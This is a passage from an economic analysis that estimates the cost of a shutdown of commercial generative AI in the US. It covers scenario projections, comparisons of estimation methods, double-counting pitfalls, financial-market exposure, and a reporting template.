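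Rival models improve the fallbacks by making it easier to change providers. In spring 2026, for example, Microsoft announced that most of its engineers would lose Claude Code in about a month and should move to its own GitHub Copilot CLI. Murphy-Hill and colleagues ended their study before the move, so they did not measure its cost, but Microsoft evidently thought a month was enough time to switch.

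Falling costs help open-weight models in particular. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a firm could run a model of a given quality with a ninth of the computing power after two years, so an emergency model on its own machines would become affordable. However, in a March 2026 poll also cited there, fewer than 6% of consumers who used AI used open models.

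People also use more AI as it gets cheaper. If σ is below 1, AI's share of costs still falls, because use grows more slowly than the price drops. Dependence on AI could then increase while AI looks less important when measured by spending.

Rivals and open-weight models make scenarios A and B less costly, but scenario C removes them too. A country could therefore become very good at coping with the failure of any one provider while becoming less able to do without generative AI altogether.

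### What productivity statistics add

If people can still return to the old way of working, a shutdown would erase roughly the productivity gain from AI. Researchers can therefore check estimates of the loss in such an economy against aggregate productivity data.

So far the productivity gains from AI appear small. Carollo and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, conclude that AI has had little effect on aggregate productivity and that the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI spread. Soto and colleagues found that productivity grew faster in the industries most exposed to AI, but that the gap has been fairly stable. AI is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. Fortune (2026) reports that the Kansas City Fed traced most of the recent gains to a few industries. Estimates by Highfill and Samuels do suggest that AI raises productivity, but the result weakens when they change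 their assumptions about when AI became widespread.

People who use AI report larger effects. According to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, workers used generative AI in 6.3% of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1% in 2024, and estimated that it saved 2.2% of hours. These figures imply a loss rate of about 26% for AI-assisted work, close to the 30% assumed for scenario B.

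Not all of the time saved with AI becomes output. In early 2025, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, calculated that users were saving 5.4% of their hours, which implied a productivity gain of 1.1% for the whole workforce. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, found that measured productivity gains were smaller than the gains executives perceived.

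The statistics may understate the gains from AI. Soto and colleagues note that in services, where statisticians often infer output from revenue, a fall in prices can look like a fall in output. New technologies also tend to raise productivity only years after firms invest in them. Even so, the data are hard to reconcile with a hidden gain of 5% or 10%. If withdrawing AI would already cost the US that much, most of the loss would have to come from fallbacks that have disappeared.

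A permanent shutdown would stop much of the construction of data centres, but an analyst should estimate that loss separately from the loss to users. Building data centres adds to GDP whether or not anyone benefits from the AI, and much of the equipment is imported. In the third quarter of 2026, imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from GDP growth as investment in computers and software added, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026).

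### Two paths for scenario C

The elasticity formula can be used to project scenario C as AI's share of costs grows from 0.8% to 2% and then 5%. If the share grew by 40% a year, it would reach 2% in just under three years and 5% in about five and a half.

On the first path, firms keep their fallbacks. The elasticity is 1.6 in the first week, which reproduces the 2.1% loss in scenario B, and rises to 3 after a year of hiring, retraining and rebuilding. On the second path, firms give up their fallbacks. The first-week elasticity drops to 1.4 when the share reaches 2% and to 1.2 when it reaches 5%, and the one-year elasticity drops to 2 and then 1.5. Apart from the 1.6, these elasticities are assumptions with no direct evidence.

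| AI's share of costs | Fallbacks | Output lost in the first week | Output lost after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | As today | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| 2% | Kept | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| 2% | Lost | 6.8% | 4.0% |
| 5% | Kept | 12.8% | 7.4% |
| 5% | Lost | 26.5% | 14.3% |

At today's output of $130 billion per working day, the first week of a shutdown now would cost about $14 billion. After a year, the loss would have fallen to a rate of about $390 billion a year. If that rate fell steadily over the year, the first year would cost about $540 billion, compared with $680 billion if nobody adapted.

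If AI made up 5% of costs, the first week would cost $83 billion if firms had kept their fallbacks and $172 billion if they had not. The yearly loss after adaptation would be $2.4 trillion with fallbacks and $4.6 trillion without them. Losing the fallbacks makes little difference while AI is a small part of costs, but it roughly doubles the loss later. By then the fallbacks would also be harder to restore, because training experienced people takes years.

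The estimated losses after a year are too low in one respect. Scenario C measures them against an economy that still has AI, but they leave out how much further AI would have spread there during the year. If AI's share would have grown by 40% in the year after a shutdown today, the loss at the end of that year would be 1.7% of output instead of 1.2%, and adaptation would have made up less than half of the initial loss.

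The formula also leaves out the fall in demand when people lose income and buy less. Bachmann and colleagues' gas model had the same gap, so they rounded their highest estimate up from 2.3% to 3%. In later models that included falling demand, the loss was up to 3.4%. An adjustment of that size would matter much less than the choice of σ.

The gap between the two paths roughly measures what fallbacks are worth. When AI makes up 5% of costs, keeping fallbacks would save about $2.2 trillion in one year of a shutdown. If a permanent shutdown had a 1% chance of starting in any given year, avoiding just one year of that extra loss would justify spending about $22 billion a year on people and systems that can work without AI.

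## Combining the estimates and checking the result

The three pricing methods give similar central figures for scenario B, in which the US loses all commercial generative AI for three working days.

| Method | Central estimate | Wider range | Includes | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value per worker-hour | $8.2 billion | $0.4 billion to $42.9 billion | Output lost in hours when people use AI | Private use, unattended agents, losses passed on to other firms |
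| Insurer's scenario | $7.8 billion | $3.1 billion to $15.6 billion | Output lost at firms that use AI | Private use, losses at firms that don't use AI |
| Input-output model | $8 billion to $12 billion | Up to $28 billion | The worker-hour figure plus losses passed on between industries | Private use, work that people make up later |

The three estimates are not independent, because they all depend on the worker-hour method's assumption that people would lose 30% of their output in the hours when they now use AI. The insurer's method assumes that firms using AI would lose 5% of their output, a figure chosen mainly because it roughly reproduces the $8.2 billion. The input-output model starts from the $8.2 billion. If people would lose 60% of their output in those hours instead of 30%, all three central estimates would be about half the true figure.

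The $7.8 billion and $8.2 billion estimates differ only because of rounding. The $12 billion estimate is higher because it adds 47 cents of indirect loss for every dollar of direct loss. Averaging $8.2 billion and $12 billion would give about $10 billion, which includes half of the indirect loss without a good reason. The range for worker-hours is very wide because it is uncertain how much people use AI and how much they would lose without it. The insurer's range is narrower because it reflects uncertainty in fewer guesses, not because the method is more precise.

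### Errors that distort the total

Analysts often double count by adding AI companies' revenue to their users' losses. Suppose someone would pay up to $50 a month for a chatbot but pays $20, and serving that person costs the provider $5. A month without the chatbot costs the user $30 of consumer surplus and the provider $15 of profit, so society loses $45. An analyst who adds the full $50 to the provider's $20 of revenue gets $70. Analysts can make the same mistake with businesses. An insurer pays its AI bill out of its premiums, so the value of its lost output already includes the AI company's revenue from that insurer.

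Analysts can count indirect losses twice if they ask firms what an outage cost them and then apply an input-output ratio to the answers. For example, a garage may report losing $10,000 in repairs that an insurer would have ordered if the insurer's AI had been working. That $10,000 is already an indirect loss. A drill at a single firm avoids the problem because the firm's customers and suppliers still have AI.

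Ignoring how people react can inflate a total even more. The Strait of Hormuz carried about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade before the war in the Middle East closed it in 2026. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports an International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate that the closure would have cut global growth in 2026 by 0.9 percentage points if nothing had offset it. Rerouted oil, extra production elsewhere, stockpiles and the economy's lower need for oil reduced the effect to about 0.3 points.

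Some of that relief was temporary, since the IMF also warned that stocks were running low. Some delays turn into permanent losses. *Progress and peril* (2026), the annual economic report of the Bank for International Settlements, points out that a farmer who misses the planting season for lack of fertiliser can't make it up later. Since there is little evidence on how much lost work people make up, an estimate should give the figures both before and after they catch up.

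Quoting insurers' payments as the whole loss understates it. Parametrix expected insurers to pay only 10% to 20% of what the CrowdStrike failure cost large US companies. Indirect losses are also hard to extract from claims records because insurers may combine payments for interrupted business with other payments, according to the National Research Council's *The Impacts of Natural Disasters* (1999).

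The $680 billion estimate is probably too high for the first year of a permanent shutdown, because scaling a short loss up to a year ignores adaptation. A less obvious version of this mistake is easy to make with growth statistics, because US statisticians report quarterly growth at an annual rate. Losing $8.2 billion would lower one quarter's GDP by 0.1% and the published growth rate by about 0.4 percentage points. Applying that 0.4% to a full year's GDP would give $130 billion, sixteen times the actual loss.

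People who produce estimates may also gain from a particular answer. An AI company facing a shutdown order would benefit from a high figure, and a campaign for a shutdown from a low one. Parametrix sells insurance against the cloud failures whose costs it estimates. In the dispute over Russian gas, studies financed by German unions and business associations forecast far larger losses than the academic economists did. An interested party can still be right, so the best response is to redo the calculation and find the input that makes the result so high or low.

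### Shares, debt and data centres

A permanent shutdown, as in scenario C, would also wipe out much of the market value of AI companies and leave their lenders with bad debts. In *After the AI Crash*, Ramzanali (2026) expected Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle to invest about $700 billion in 2026. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England puts the debts and off-balance-sheet commitments of the largest technology companies at over $4 trillion. Some of that total is unrelated to AI. The Bank expects these companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026.

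Many of these companies also finance each other. For example, a chip maker might invest in an AI company, which then promises to buy its chips. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) covers 14 such deals since 2023. Investors put in about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, and the companies they financed promised them $1.4 trillion of future revenue. A shutdown could cost the chip maker both its sales and its investment. But adding the three sums would overstate the exposure, because the AI company may use the money it receives to pay for the chips it has promised to buy.

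Estimates of how much AI investment contributes to US growth vary widely. BIS cites estimates that it added roughly one percentage point to growth in 2025. Wray's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes 40% of growth in the first half of that year to the AI boom, while Ramzanali puts the share for the same period at over 90%. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) reports about a third as of August 2026. The estimates may differ partly because they define AI differently, since Wray also says the wider technology sector accounted for virtually all growth in early 2025.

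Imports also matter because spending on imported equipment adds to investment but not to GDP. If a company builds a data centre for $100 million, including $60 million of imported equipment, investment rises by $100 million but GDP rises by only $40 million. In the third quarter of 2026, the US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4%, and investment in information-processing equipment grew at 37.4% (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). Econbrowser found that imports offset nearly all of the boost to GDP from this investment, but its calculation excludes the construction of data centres and power stations, which uses more domestic labour.

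Ending this investment would also free up workers and materials. Baker (2026) writes in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that businesses in parts of the country can't find construction workers because of the AI boom, and that investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. Some of the freed workers would find other projects, though not immediately.

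Adding the fall in share prices to lost output would count lost profits twice. Suppose investors expect a company to earn $10 billion a year indefinitely and discount future profits at 5% a year. Its shares are then worth $200 billion. If a permanent shutdown makes them worthless, the $200 billion is today's value of the profits the company will no longer earn, which the estimate of lost output already includes year by year. Investors may also have been too optimistic, in which case part of the fall only corrects their mistake.

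In scenario B this company would lose about $120 million of profit over three working days, which justifies a fall of only 0.06% in its share price. A larger fall would mean that investors expected more shutdowns or stricter rules. Such expectations can move prices substantially. Ya Libnan's *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq Composite share index fell 5.5% in a day after the midterm elections, because investors feared that the Democrats' victory would slow data-centre construction. The $2.5 trillion fall happened without any AI being shut down and was about 300 times the direct loss in scenario B.

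A credit crisis would be a real additional cost. According to BIS, one could start if a sharp fall in AI shares led investors to reassess the debts of companies in general, making lenders more cautious with all of them. Small and medium-sized firms that borrow from private credit funds are especially exposed, because these funds have about 15% of their portfolios in AI and information technology. A bakery that has never used AI might then lose its loan and close. Neither the direct loss nor an input-output model would include the bakery's lost output, so an analyst should add it on a separate line. Households might also spend less. Baker thinks gains on shares explain much of the recent growth in consumer spending.

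Losses on shares do less damage if they don't spread to lenders. The dot-com crash of 2000 wiped $8.3 trillion off US shares, Ramzanali reports, and a fairly mild recession followed. In the 2008 financial crisis, US household wealth fell by $17 trillion and nearly nine million Americans lost their jobs. *When it all comes crashing down*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, gives an estimate by the economist Gita Gopinath that an AI crash on the scale of the dot-com crash could cost American households over $20 trillion and foreign investors $15 trillion. Most of this lost wealth would not be lost output.

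*Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (Adrian and Gourinchas, 2026) cites an IMF scenario in which a moderate fall in AI shares and tighter credit reduce global growth by 0.4%. A loss of 0.4% of US output would be about $130 billion a year. Scenario C could easily cost more, because AI shares would fall more sharply.

Scenario B probably wouldn't cause a credit crisis if investors believed that AI was coming back. In one week of November 2026, companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion in value, but the Bank of England saw only limited effects on other markets. However, its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that AI financing has become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes stress more likely to spread.

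Adding the construction cost of unused data centres to lost output would count the same loss twice. Companies have already spent that money, and the loss is the service the centres would have provided, which is already part of lost output. Electricity companies also plan to invest $1.4 trillion between 2025 and 2030, partly to supply data centres. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists quotes Ari Peskoe, a Harvard specialist in electricity law, who expects some of these companies to ask regulators to let them recover the cost from all customers if demand collapses. Higher bills would then move the loss from shareholders to households without adding to it.

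### Deaths, security and harms that would stop

Money is a poor measure of some of the most serious effects. Suppose doctors would have used generative AI in 100,000 urgent cases during scenario B, and losing it raises each patient's risk of death by one in 10,000. Ten more people would die. At $13 million a death, close to the value that US regulators use, this adds $130 million to the cost, less than 2% of the direct loss. Rounding the total would hide these deaths, so an estimate should report them separately. The number of cases and the added risk are both invented, and to replace them hospitals would have to record how often AI changes an urgent decision.

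Emergency services need a separate count too, because a few minutes' delay in sending an ambulance can kill someone without changing GDP. Disaster researchers have long had this problem with losses that have no price. PreventionWeb, a website on disaster risk, notes that counting all direct, indirect and intangible losses would give much higher totals than counting only the direct losses that people usually record.

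Defensive cybersecurity is difficult to price because the damage may come months later. Software companies have little time to fix flaws before criminals exploit them. According to Vamvakidis and Wu, companies had almost no time in more than 70% of the cases reported this year. In 2021 the share was less than half as large, and companies usually had almost 300 days.

AI can speed up both attack and defence, but scenario B would affect defence more. Companies that rely on commercial AI to find and fix security flaws would lose it, while attackers could keep using open-weight models on their own machines. The Bank of England warns that criminals can remove the safeguards from such models more easily. An analyst could report how many urgent security fixes the shutdown would delay and by how long, even without a cost estimate for the attacks that might follow.

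A shutdown would also stop some harms, such as fraud that criminals commit with commercial AI and pollution from the gas turbines that power some data centres. An estimate of net cost should subtract these harms, though over three days they are probably small. It should not subtract the danger that led the government to order the shutdown. The rule that a shutdown is justified when p × H exceeds C already includes that danger in H, the harm prevented. Subtracting it from the cost C as well would count it twice and make the shutdown seem more justified than it is.

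### A template for reporting

A single headline figure hides most of these choices. *Economic loss*, a paper on estimating flood damage, lists ignoring the needs of the end user among the common pitfalls. An official considering a shutdown needs to know at least what the estimate covers and which assumption could overturn it. For scenario B, a short report could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
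| Scenario | All commercial generative AI in the US off for three working days, with no notice and no exemptions |
| Date | Autumn 2026, compared with the same days with AI running |
| Direct loss | $8.2 billion, or 2.1% of output |
| Indirect loss | Up to $4 billion |
| Range for the total | $3 billion to $24 billion, before people make up any work |
| Most sensitive assumption | People lose 30% of their output in the hours when they now use AI |
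| Reported separately | Household benefits of up to $1.5 billion, which partly overlap with lost output; deaths and injuries; delayed security fixes |

The date matters because use is growing quickly. The low end of the range assumes a 10% loss rate and no indirect loss. The high end assumes a 60% loss rate and 47 cents of indirect loss per dollar of direct loss. Both loss rates are judgements. The estimate is most sensitive to the loss rate. Raising it from 10% to 60% increases the direct loss from $2.7 billion to $16.4 billion, while raising the share of hours with AI from 5% to 11% increases the direct loss only from $5.9 billion to $12.9 billion.

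The report should also list the evidence for each input:

| Input | Value | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per working day | $130 billion | National accounts | Strong |
| Share of work hours with AI | 7% | Worker surveys, which give 6.3% for the second quarter of 2026 | Moderate, because people estimate their own use |
| Output lost in those hours | 30% | Workers' estimates of time saved, which imply about 26% | Weak, because few people have worked without AI recently |
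| Indirect loss per dollar of direct loss | $0 to $0.47 | A model of large blackouts | Weak, because the event is so different |
| Lost work that people make up later | None to half | Italian programmers, who seem to have made up little | Weak, because it covers one occupation in 2023 |

A ninefold range may still be useful, since estimates of damage from natural disasters also vary widely. Preliminary estimates of Hurricane Ian's property damage, made after the storm, ranged from $42 billion to $258 billion, according to The Conversation (2022), and didn't include losses from interrupted business.

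### Three checks on the result

One check is to compare the estimate with Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban, during which Italian programmers produced 6.4% less. In the US, about 80% of programmers and 45% of all workers now use generative AI at work. If output losses were proportional to those shares, the whole US economy would lose 3.6% of its output, or $14 billion over three days. This is higher than the $8.2 billion estimate but within its range. This method probably overstates losses in other occupations, because most workers use AI less intensively than programmers do, though programmers themselves now rely on it far more than in 2023.

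Total spending on AI provides a rough lower limit on the cost of a shutdown, because users should value AI at more than they pay for it. The US AI sector produces about $250 billion a year, or $3 billion over three working days. The direct loss is a little under three times that. An estimate well below $3 billion would need an explanation, such as that the work can easily wait. Spending does not provide an upper limit. Helium, for example, accounts for a small part of the cost of making computer chips, but BIS describes it as indispensable, and a shortage could hold up the whole supply chain.

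To set an upper limit on the direct loss, an analyst can assume that all AI-assisted hours would produce nothing. If those hours make up 7% of work hours, the loss is $27.3 billion over three days. A higher estimate implies that the shutdown would also stop some work done without AI, so the analyst should identify the bottleneck and show how much work depends on it.
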